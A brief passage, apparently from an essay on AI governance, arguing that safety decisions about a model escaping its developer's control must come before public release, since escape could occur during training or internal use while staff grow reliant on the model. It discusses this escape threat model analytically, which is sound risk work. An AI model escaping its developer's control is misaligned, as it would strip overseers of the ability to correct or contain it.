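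The decision therefore has to come earlier than it does for other harms. A model may escape its developer's control during training or internal use, before the developer considers releasing it publicly. By then the developer may have relied on the model for months to write code and run experiments, and almost everyone who works there will have an interest in concluding that it is too late for mitigation.
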